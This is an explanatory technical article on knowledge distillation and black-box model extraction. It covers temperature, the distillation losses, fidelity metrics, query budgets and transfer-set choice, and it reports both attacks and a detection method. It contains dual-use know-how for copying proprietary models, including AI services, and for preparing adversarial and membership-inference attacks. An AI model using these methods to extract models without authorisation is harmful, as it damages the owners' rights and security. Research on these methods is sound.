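# Distilling a black-box model into a surrogate: how closely the copy matches and when it fails

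## Training a surrogate on a target's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model (the surrogate) on the outputs of another (the target). Most of the literature calls the surrogate the student and the target the teacher. In black-box distillation, whoever trains the surrogate can send inputs to the target and read its outputs, but cannot see its internals.

Someone picks a set of inputs, say fifty thousand photographs, sends each one to the target, and stores the answer with the photograph. These pairs form the transfer set. A second model then trains on them in the ordinary way, using the target's answers as labels even where they are wrong. The two models need not share an architecture, and nobody needs to know the true labels. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that a provider may charge for each query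 or notice a customer who sends too many, so there is usually a query budget.

The oldest reason to build a surrogate is that a small model that behaves like a large one is cheaper to run. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A surrogate can also serve as an explanation, with a simple, readable model standing in for an opaque one in a field like medical diagnosis. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives this use as a reason to want a close match. Security researchers use surrogates to test robustness. They search for inputs that fool the surrogate, whose insides they can see, and then try those inputs on the target, as in *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024). Some surrogates are unauthorised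 copies. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of making such copies from 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that six companies made unauthorised copies.

These purposes call for different surrogates. Jagielski and Papernot observe that a thief who wants to stop paying for a service is satisfied with a copy that gives correct answers, whereas someone preparing an attack on the target wants a copy that reproduces the target's answers, including its mistakes.

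### Classifiers and their boundaries

Most research on distillation has used classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

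A classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. A service gives a hard label if it reports only that class, and a soft label if it reports the probability of every class.

Every possible input to a classifier can be represented as a point in a space, so a photograph with a thousand pixel values is a point in a thousand dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. Jagielski and Papernot draw the simplest case, a straight line that separates crosses from dots, and add a second line nearby that separates them in the same way. The two lines agree on every plotted point but disagree on any point that falls between them. Similarly, a surrogate trained on a finite number of the target's answers can match all of them and still differ from the target on other inputs.

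Boundaries can also run very close to ordinary inputs, which makes adversarial examples possible. Lukyanov and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small fixed distance of a correctly classified input x but gets a different answer from the classifier. It transfers from surrogate to target if the two models give the same answer at x and the same new answer at x′.

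### From compressed ensembles to soft labels

The idea goes back to *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil. They worked with ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models and are accurate but large and slow. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015), they collected or synthesised many unlabelled inputs, labelled them with the ensemble, and trained a single neural network on the result. Because realistic unlabelled inputs were hard to find, they devised MUNGE, a procedure that makes new inputs by combining and perturbing existing ones. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that the small networks sometimes had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

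*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave "distillation" its name and the method its usual form. It starts from the probabilities that a good classifier gives to wrong answers. The classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. These probabilities carry information about how the target generalises, and a hard label contains none of it.

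A confident classifier gives the wrong classes tiny probabilities. In the handwritten-digit example of Hinton and colleagues, one picture of a 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and for another picture of a 2 it may be the other way round. This real difference between the pictures has almost no effect on training because both probabilities are so close to zero.

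### Temperature and the distillation loss

Their solution was to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. Suppose a target looks at the BMW and produces logits of 8 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
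|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 0.9817 | 0.6652 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.0180 | 0.2447 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0900 |

The hard label is just "car". The soft label at temperature 1 also shows that garbage truck is about 55 times as probable as carrot, but these two wrong classes together hold less than 2% of the probability, so a surrogate could reverse them with hardly any increase in its loss. At temperature 4 they hold a third of the probability. Raising the temperature adds no information and reduces the ratio between truck and carrot to 2.7, but it gives the wrong classes enough probability for their order to matter in training.

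The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two terms:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q(1)) + α · T² · H(p(T), q(T))

Here p is the target's probabilities and q is the surrogate's, with the temperature in brackets. The true label y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a fixed a is smallest when b equals a. The first term therefore rewards the surrogate for being right and the second for matching the target, and the weight α sets the balance between them. Many later papers, including *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021), write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the surrogate. After training, the surrogate runs at temperature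 1.

Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true-label term. A small surrogate usually cannot match the soft labels exactly, and they found that it helped for the surrogate to err towards the true label. The true-label term is therefore useful for accuracy, but it makes the copy less faithful because it pulls the surrogate away from the target wherever the target is wrong. Stanton and colleagues set its weight to zero in their main experiments for this reason.

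The factor T² corrects a side effect of temperature. Training adjusts the surrogate according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss changes when each logit changes. For the matching term, before the T² factor, the gradient with respect to the surrogate's logit zᵢ is

(1/T) · (qᵢ − pᵢ)

Raising T shrinks the gradient because the 1/T factor falls and the flattened distributions lie closer together. Multiplying by T² roughly cancels both effects, so α keeps about the same meaning at different temperatures. Suppose a surrogate has the right logit for the car but has swapped the other two, giving logits of 8, 0 and 4. At temperature 1, the gradient on its garbage-truck logit has a magnitude of about 0.018. At temperature 4, with the T² factor, it is 0.62, about 35 times larger.

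At very high temperatures the matching term turns into something simpler. When x is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and if T is large then every zᵢ/T is small. Call the target's logits vᵢ and the number of classes N. If the logits of each model average to zero, the gradient, including the T² factor, becomes

(1/N) · (zᵢ − vᵢ)

which is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared difference between the two models' logits. Matching soft labels at high temperature therefore amounts to matching logits, which Ba and Caruana had already done directly. In the example of the swapped classes the gradient reaches 1.19 at temperature 20, on its way to a limit of 1.33.

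The zero-average condition is stronger than necessary. Kim and colleagues worked out the high-temperature limit without it and found that the surrogate's logits approach the target's up to a single constant added to all of them. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, argue that training leaves each model's average logit where it started, near zero, but Kim and colleagues measured surrogates whose logit sums moved far from zero as the temperature rose. This disagreement hardly matters for copying a target's answers, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. In an example from Ba and Caruana, logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10. At the other extreme, as T approaches zero, the gradient depends only on whether the two models have the same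 top class.

In the 2015 experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one trained without it made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The resulting surrogate misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test images of a 3. After they raised its built-in preference for that class by an amount tuned on the test set itself, it classified 98.6% of them correctly. Since the surrogate had never seen a 3, it could only have learned the class from the probability of "3" in the target's answers about other digits. All of these results measure accuracy against the true labels, not how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target.

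No single temperature is best, and recent work has not produced a rule for choosing one. On MNIST, anything above 8 gave similar results for surrogates with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, but with only 30 units per layer the best range was 2.5 to 4. Hinton and colleagues took this to mean that a very small surrogate does better when it ignores the target's most negative logits. In 2021 Kim and colleagues trained a surrogate on a 100-class image task using the matching term alone. Its accuracy rose from 72.90% at temperature 1 to 75.15% at temperature 20, and to 75.54% with direct logit matching. Frank and Davis report in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) that practitioners still mostly search over a grid of values or borrow one from an earlier paper. They link the right choice to other details of training, such as the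 optimiser. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that most methods for language models leave the temperature at 1.

Hinton's recipe uses the same temperature on both sides. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) notes that this is unnecessary, citing a 2024 result in which surrogates generalised better with no temperature on their own side. However, using different temperatures can reduce fidelity. With equal temperatures, a perfect fit means the surrogate's probabilities equal the target's at every temperature, including 1. If only the target's side is at temperature 4, a surrogate that fits the BMW photograph perfectly still gives "car" as its top answer, but with 67% confidence instead of the target's 98%.

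### What a black box takes away

Hinton and his co-authors compressed models that they had trained themselves. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, note that an outsider has no access to the target's parameters (the weights set by training), the activations of its inner layers or its gradients, and usually none to its training data. They give the example of FaceNet, which Google trained on some 200 million face images that are not public, while an outsider might manage to gather a few thousand.

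Some forms of distillation don't work on a black-box model because they need more than its outputs. FitNets, a 2015 method that Papamakarios describes, trains the surrogate's middle layers to predict the target's middle layers, so it needs the target's activations. Papamakarios's own method matches derivatives, teaching the surrogate how the target's output shifts when the input changes slightly, so it needs the target's gradients. The 2015 distillation loss, by contrast, needs only the target's output probabilities p, because its gradient is computed through the surrogate alone. The result then depends on how many of those probabilities the target returns.

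Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access. The true-label term never involves the target, so it survives at every level if the true labels are available. The matching term fares as follows:

| Access | What the target returns | What remains of the matching term |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The most likely class | Ordinary training on the target's label; temperature has no effect |
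| Label and score | That class and its probability | The target's confidence, but nothing about which wrong classes are plausible |
| Top-k scores | The k most likely classes and their probabilities | Soft labels for the listed classes; the split among the others is a guess |
| Scores | The probability of every class | The full term at any temperature |
| Logits | The raw score of every class | The full term, and direct matching of logits |

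At the fourth level, the returned probabilities are enough to apply temperature, although Vo and colleagues leave it out of their method on the ground that it requires the target's logits. Jagielski and colleagues give a formula that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives the same result as softmax at temperature T, because the power 1/T divides each logit by T and the rescaling cancels the remaining common factor. Applied with T = 4 to the temperature-1 column for the BMW, the formula reproduces the temperature-4 column. Taking logarithms of the probabilities also recovers the logits, up to an added constant that does not affect the softmax.

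The trick needs precise probabilities. If the service rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 for the BMW. Raising the carrot's zero to a power still gives zero, so the recovered soft label at temperature 4 is 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

When the target returns only labels, raising them to a power recovers nothing, because 1 and 0 stay the same. *Make me an Expert* (2025) assumes hard labels because many commercial interfaces return only a final prediction. In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume hard labels and no training data. They first train a preliminary surrogate, then use its soft labels in place of the missing probabilities. These soft labels match the target's only as far as the preliminary surrogate has learned to imitate the target. Proprietary language models often return text without probabilities,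 and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this case.

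## How closeness between surrogate and target is measured

In the 2015 digit experiments, the target made 67 errors and the distilled surrogate made 74. These counts don't show how many images both models got wrong.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals that a surrogate s might have with respect to a target f:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that s(x) = y, where the input x and its true label y come from the task's own distribution. The target doesn't appear in this definition, so a surrogate can beat it.
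- **Fidelity** is the probability that s(x) = f(x), where x comes from some stated distribution. Here the true label doesn't appear.
- **Functional equivalence** means that s(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes fidelity as accuracy measured against the target's answers instead of the true labels, so anyone who can query the target can measure it without labelled data. Measuring it uses queries, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting any validation inputs that the target labels towards the query budget.

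Two networks can be functionally equivalent even if their weights differ. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same for every input, so the original and altered networks can't be distinguished by querying them.

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and fidelity with a plot of points from two classes, a few of which the target misclassifies. One surrogate classifies every point correctly, so it has perfect accuracy but disagrees with the target on exactly the points the target gets wrong. Another classifies every point as the target does, including the mistakes, but its boundary runs slightly differently between the points. It has perfect fidelity on those points but isn't functionally equivalent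 to the target. If the target were right on 90 points out of 100, the first surrogate would have a fidelity of 90%, and the second would have an accuracy of 90%.

It helps to split these figures into parts. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) defines joint accuracy as the share of inputs that both models get right. Fidelity adds the inputs on which both give the same wrong answer, while the surrogate's accuracy adds the inputs on which it is right and the target is wrong. Subtracting one from the other gives

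fidelity − accuracy = (target's errors copied) − (target's errors corrected)

Neither term on the right can exceed the target's error rate. If the target is 96% accurate, the surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ by at most 4 percentage points. In 2019 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues copied two image classifiers, with accuracies of 95.75% and 97.36%, using two training methods and three query budgets. The twelve surrogates had accuracies from 53% to 97%, and each one's fidelity was within 0.9 points of its accuracy.

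Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no measure that all of them reported. Accuracy was the most common, but a surrogate's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity.

### Top-1 agreement and KL divergence

Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of n test inputs on which the two models have the same most likely class. Average predictive KL compares the whole soft labels. For one input, with target probabilities p and surrogate probabilities q, it is

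KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The measure is the average of this over the test inputs.

The two measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose a target sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and two surrogates are trained to copy it. The table shows the probability each model gives to "cat" on three pictures, with KL calculated using natural logarithms.

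| | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Picture 2 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Picture 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Top-1 agreement | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average KL | | 0.39 | 0.0015 |

Surrogate A gives the right class every time, but its confidence is badly wrong. Surrogate B is almost a perfect copy, but its answer for picture 2 differs from the target's because the target's top classes were nearly tied and a difference of two percentage points was enough to change the answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of outputs to argue that hard labels can overstate or understate how similar two models are.

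A is the better copy on these pictures for a program that acts only on the class, but B is far better for someone who wants to know how sure the target is. Jagielski and colleagues mention one use of the second kind, membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. The attack benefits from a surrogate that reproduces the target's confidence.

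KL divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under the target, and one such input makes the average infinite too. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and never exceeds 1. In the table it averages 0.36 for A and 0.013 for B. Both measures need soft labels, so when the target returns only a class, top-1 agreement is the only option.

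### Agreement that comes from accuracy alone

Two accurate models of the same task agree most of the time, even if neither was trained on the other's answers, because each question has only one right answer and both models usually give it.

Call the two accuracies a and b, with a the larger. The models' errors together cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. On everything else, a share of at least a + b − 1, both are right and therefore agree. In the other direction, the better model must be right on at least a − b of the inputs where the worse one is wrong, and there they disagree. So

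a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − (a − b)

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the same limits in terms of disagreement.

Stanton and colleagues take three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The table below gives the limits on agreement for each pair and the agreement expected if their errors were independent. The expected agreement is a range because two models that are both wrong may or may not choose the same wrong class.

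| Accuracies | Floor | If errors are independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 95% | 50% | 52.3–54.5% | 60% |
| 75% and 95% | 70% | 71.3–72.5% | 80% |
| 55% and 75% | 30% | 41.3–52.5% | 80% |

The 75% model must agree with the 95% model at least ten percentage points more often than the 55% model does. Judged on agreement alone, the 75% model would look like the better distillation, even though neither model was distilled. The digit experiments are a more extreme case. The small network trained without the target made 146 errors on the 10,000 test images, so it must have agreed with the target on at least 97.87% of them.

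Stanton and colleagues use a control to separate agreement that comes from copying the target from agreement that comes from being good at the task. They distil a surrogate s from the target t, then use the same procedure to distil a surrogate s′ from a second, independently trained target. They then measure how often each surrogate agrees with t. If s agreed with t on 85% of the test inputs and s′ on 83%, most of the 85% would come from both surrogates being good at the task, and only two percentage points would be specific to having copied t. If s′ agreed with t on only 70%, the distillation would have transferred much more of what is peculiar to t.

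Using a second target model as a control is better than assuming independent errors, because the same inputs are hard for different models. Both may misclassify a blurred photograph, for example, and the control accounts for such coincidences, which the independence calculation leaves out. The second target must be trained in the same way as the first. A researcher who trained the original can do this, but an outsider with access to a commercial service usually can't.

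An outsider who has some true labels can still correct for accuracy by formula. Error consistency, a measure that Goel and colleagues build on, is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the same share for independent models with those accuracies. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance. It has an odd flaw for judging copies: two models that are always wrong, in different ways, get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and can use probabilities instead of hard labels.

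One of the 2019 surrogates illustrates these corrections. It was built with 250 queries to a target that had 95.75% accuracy on a ten-class image task. The surrogate's own accuracy was 87.98% and its fidelity was 88.79%, but the two accuracies alone guarantee at least 83.7% agreement and cap it at 92.2%. The surrogate is therefore about 60% of the way from the lowest possible agreement to the highest. The CAPA formula for multiple-choice questions, applied to hard labels with ten options, gives it a score of only 0.29. The two figures differ because CAPA counts the accuracy gap against the surrogate and the first figure does not.

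CAPA is less suitable for comparing a surrogate with its target when it uses soft labels. It then measures how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the target gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a perfect copy would agree with it only about half the time, so the copy can score well below 1. The KL divergence between them would correctly be zero.

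### Agreement depends on the test inputs

Readers can interpret a fidelity figure only if they know which inputs it covers. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues reported two figures for each surrogate, its agreement with the target on held-out data resembling the target's training data and its agreement on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. One of their targets was a small neural network that predicted race from census records. After 1,112 queries, the surrogate agreed with it on 98.17% of the held-out records but only 94.32% of the uniform inputs, so the disagreement rate was about three times as high on the uniform inputs. After 11,125 queries, both agreement figures were above 99.9%. Jagielski and colleagues found that the gap can exceed 30 percentage points for image classifiers.

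The right test inputs depend on what the surrogate is for. A surrogate meant to replace a paid service should be tested on the inputs customers send, while one meant for preparing adversarial examples should be tested on slightly altered inputs, because the attack will use those. Researchers who test on altered inputs also have to report the largest change they permitted, because it ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 among the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared.

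Uniformly sampled inputs suit claims about the whole function. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, study decision trees, which classify an input by a series of tests on its features. Some branches of a tree may apply to combinations of features that hardly ever occur in real records. A surrogate could be wrong about all of those branches without lowering its score on a natural test set. Uniform sampling reaches each branch with a probability proportional to the space it covers. For photographs, though, it is a poor guide to ordinary use, since an image with random pixel values is just static. The result also depends on the sampling range, which was −1 to 1 for each numeric feature in the 2016 experiments.

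Fidelity is an average, even on a well-chosen distribution. Two surrogates that each agree with the target on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10%, if they differ from the target on different inputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) looked for such disagreement by making thousands of variants of each surrogate, randomly switching off a small share of its units at prediction time. When the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and 1% to 3% of units were off, between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one variant.

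That range overstates how different any two surrogates are, because each set held 5,000 variants and a person was counted if even one variant gave a different prediction. The most divergent variant differed from the reference model on 8% to 10% of people. All the variants also came from one trained surrogate, so the experiment doesn't show how much separately trained copies would differ. It does support the narrower conclusion Baltz and colleagues draw, that a high fidelity score doesn't determine what a surrogate will predict for a particular person.

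### What a finite test can establish

Suppose a surrogate matches the target on every one of n test inputs, drawn independently from the stated distribution. If the true rate of disagreement is ε, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The largest ε that still leaves this chance at 5% or more is

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A perfect score on n inputs therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the models disagree on no more than about 3 in n. With the 10,000 uniform inputs that Tramèr and colleagues used, the limit is 0.03%. That is a tiny rate, but 0.03% of all possible images is still an astronomical number of images.

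Agreement scores below 100% have sampling error. At 90% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points with 10,000 test inputs and ±1.9 with 1,000. Comparing methods that differ by less than this requires more test data, or at least testing them on exactly the same inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues advise against using part of a standard test set as queries and testing on the rest, because the results are then hard to compare with earlier ones.

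A fidelity estimate can't prove that a surrogate is equivalent to its target, even with more samples. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output is zero almost everywhere. With 256 possible values per input feature, a network nine units wide can give a non-zero output on fewer than one input in 16 million. A surrogate that always returned zero would fail a test on 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random only about once in 1,700 tries. They also show that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights. They prove this by building pairs of networks that differ only on inputs that solve a number puzzle with no known fast solution, so finding out whether the networks differ is as hard as solving the puzzle.

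For simpler models, one can prove that the surrogate matches the target from the model's structure instead of relying on sampling. A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknown numbers. Its log-odds, which can be computed from the probability it returns, are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries determine the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

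Khouna and colleagues recover decision trees exactly, using a service that takes an input and returns the nearest one to which the target gives a different answer. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes and queries the service for such an input within each box. If there is none, the target gives a single answer throughout the box, and that part of the copy is finished. When every box is finished, the copy is functionally equivalent to the target. Both methods assume that the attacker knows what kind of model the target is.

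### Fidelity against queries

Almost any method does better with more queries, so a final fidelity score is weak evidence of how good the method is. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, but those done without real images often used more than a million.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its own predictions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach a fixed level of fidelity. For claims of functional equivalence, they prefer tests that include uniform inputs.

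One of their examples, which uses accuracy instead of fidelity, shows why the comparison point matters. The DFME attack has to estimate the target's gradients from its predictions, and it reached 81.13% accuracy on a ten-class image task after 20 million queries. The MEGEX attack, which reads gradients directly from the target's explanations, reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61% after 20 million. MEGEX was therefore about ten points more accurate with the same number of queries, and it needed only an eighth as many to match DFME's accuracy. Readers couldn't see that reduction in queries if a paper reported only the final accuracies.

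A single request for an explanation may cause the service to run its model many times, so Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count requests or runs of the target. Two curves are comparable only if the attackers also started with the same knowledge. When Oliynyk and colleagues grouped 47 papers by the data, outputs and architecture available to the attacker, no group had more than 11 papers.

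## Which inputs are queried and what the target reveals

How much a query improves the copy's fidelity depends on the input and on how much of its output the target returns. Someone copying a bird classifier might have bird photographs, holiday snapshots, or no images at all, and the service might return 200 probabilities or a single name.

### Images like the target's own

The easiest transfer set to learn from comes from the same source as the target's training data. Jagielski and colleagues tested this in 2019 on two standard collections of small colour images, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers). They sent the target some of its own training images and trained a surrogate on those images and the probabilities it returned. They then repeated the experiment with the remaining training images added, unlabelled. The table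 gives fidelity on test images.

| | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled images added | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN, queried images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN, unlabelled images added | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

Without the unlabelled images, disagreement roughly halves each time the number of queries quadruples, falling from 46% to 26% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 10% to 5% on SVHN. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on defending models against copying, proves a bound that shrinks at the same rate, as 1/√n for n queries. The bound is on the gap between a surrogate's average loss on its queries and its average loss on new inputs from the same distribution. It limits loss and doesn't predict fidelity, so the match may be partly coincidence. If the trend continued, cutting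 the CIFAR-10 disagreement from 13% to about 1.6% would take 256,000 queries, about five times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

### Unlabelled images in place of queries

The surrogates in the rows with unlabelled images were trained with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. MixMatch makes several altered versions of each unlabelled image, for instance by shifting or flipping it, and averages the surrogate's predictions for them. It sharpens that average towards the top class and trains on it as a label. It also blends pairs of images and their labels, which discourages predictions that change abruptly between images.

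This saves queries because the unlabelled images already show which images belong together, which is much of what a classifier has to learn. Photographs of horses tend to look more like one another than like photographs of ships, so a boundary that avoids cutting through a dense group of similar images is usually about right. The target's answers are then needed mainly to name the groups. On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries (25 per class) beat the ordinary method with 4,000.

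Unlabelled images contain no information about the target's individual mistakes. At 250 queries on CIFAR-10, MixMatch raised fidelity by 35.2 percentage points and accuracy by 34.6, so nearly all the gain in fidelity came from the surrogate becoming more accurate. The copier had an advantage in this experiment, because the unlabelled images were the target's own training set.

### Copying a model trained on a billion images

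Jagielski and colleagues also copied a much larger target, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. The target was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They had none of the Instagram images, so they queried the target with either a tenth or all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images.

The results use top-5 fidelity, which is more forgiving than top-1 agreement. By analogy with top-5 accuracy, the surrogate scores a match if the target's answer is among its five most likely classes. These are the figures for the larger of two surrogates, a network with 200 layers:

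| What the surrogate trained on | 10% of ImageNet | 100% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's true labels, no queries | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| Target's probabilities for all 1,000 classes | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Target's five highest probabilities | 86.7% | 95.9% |

The first row is a control network that never queried the target. It already matched the target on 95.1% of test images by this measure, and 1.3 million queries added 1.1 points. With a tenth of the images, the queries added 1.4 points.

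Revealing only the five highest of the 1,000 probabilities made almost no difference. With five probabilities instead of all 1,000, the larger surrogate did slightly worse with all the images and slightly better with a tenth of them, while the smaller surrogate did slightly better in both cases. This is unsurprising if a confident classifier's five highest probabilities usually add up to nearly 1.

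Unlabelled data helped here too. In the 10% setting, the surrogate also learned to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated by. This task needs no labels, so it could use the 90% of images the copier hadn't sent to the target. It raised fidelity from 86.4% to 88.2%. Even then, the best surrogate's top-1 accuracy was 64.5%, about 20 points below the target's.

### Public images from another domain

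Outsiders often lack images like those the target was trained on, so they may send whatever they can download. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, trained four image classifiers as targets and sent each one 60,000 random images from ImageNet. For each image, the target returned a probability for every class. The table compares the resulting surrogates with ones trained on the target's answers to its own training images. All figures are accuracies, because Orekondy and colleagues didn't report fidelity.

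| Target's task | Target | Surrogate from target's own images | Surrogate from ImageNet images | Target's classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 42% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 15% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 0% |

In the bird experiment, the surrogate learned to name species that were almost entirely missing from its transfer set. A bird classifier given a photograph of a dog still has to spread its probability over 200 bird species, and the way it does so presumably depends on the colours and textures it uses to tell birds apart. A surrogate can learn those cues from the classifier's output on the dog photograph. But the classifier's own training set had only 6,000 images, so using ImageNet took ten times as many queries and still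 produced a slightly worse copy.

These surrogates, like their targets, began as networks trained on ImageNet, so they could recognise many objects before the first query. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces. With $30 worth of queries, they got surrogates with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, but they used photographs of faces because the service returned nothing for other images.

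The surrogate is less accurate when the query images are further from the target's task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used images from three other collections to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Images from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same larger pool of photographs, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Surrogates reached at most 66.6% with images of house numbers and 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST. When they blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with images from another collection, accuracy fell as the share of the other collection rose.

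The choice of queries matters less when the task is easy. A surrogate of an SVHN classifier reached 84% accuracy after training only on images of random noise. Truong and colleagues suggest that telling digits apart needs simpler features than telling animals apart, so the surrogate can learn them from almost any images.

Results for the same pair of collections can differ a lot between papers. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) also sent CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. After 50,000 queries, its surrogate had 79.9% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the surrogate of Truong and colleagues. The two teams used the same image collection but different networks and training settings, so the choice of collection can't explain the gap.

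Unusual images can also reveal that someone is copying the target. HODA, a method for detecting copying, uses snapshots of the target saved during training to check how early its answer for each incoming image stopped changing. The answer stops changing early for many ordinary images, but for few of the images that copiers send. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that 100 queries are enough to identify a copier with a high success rate.

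### Choosing queries as the answers arrive

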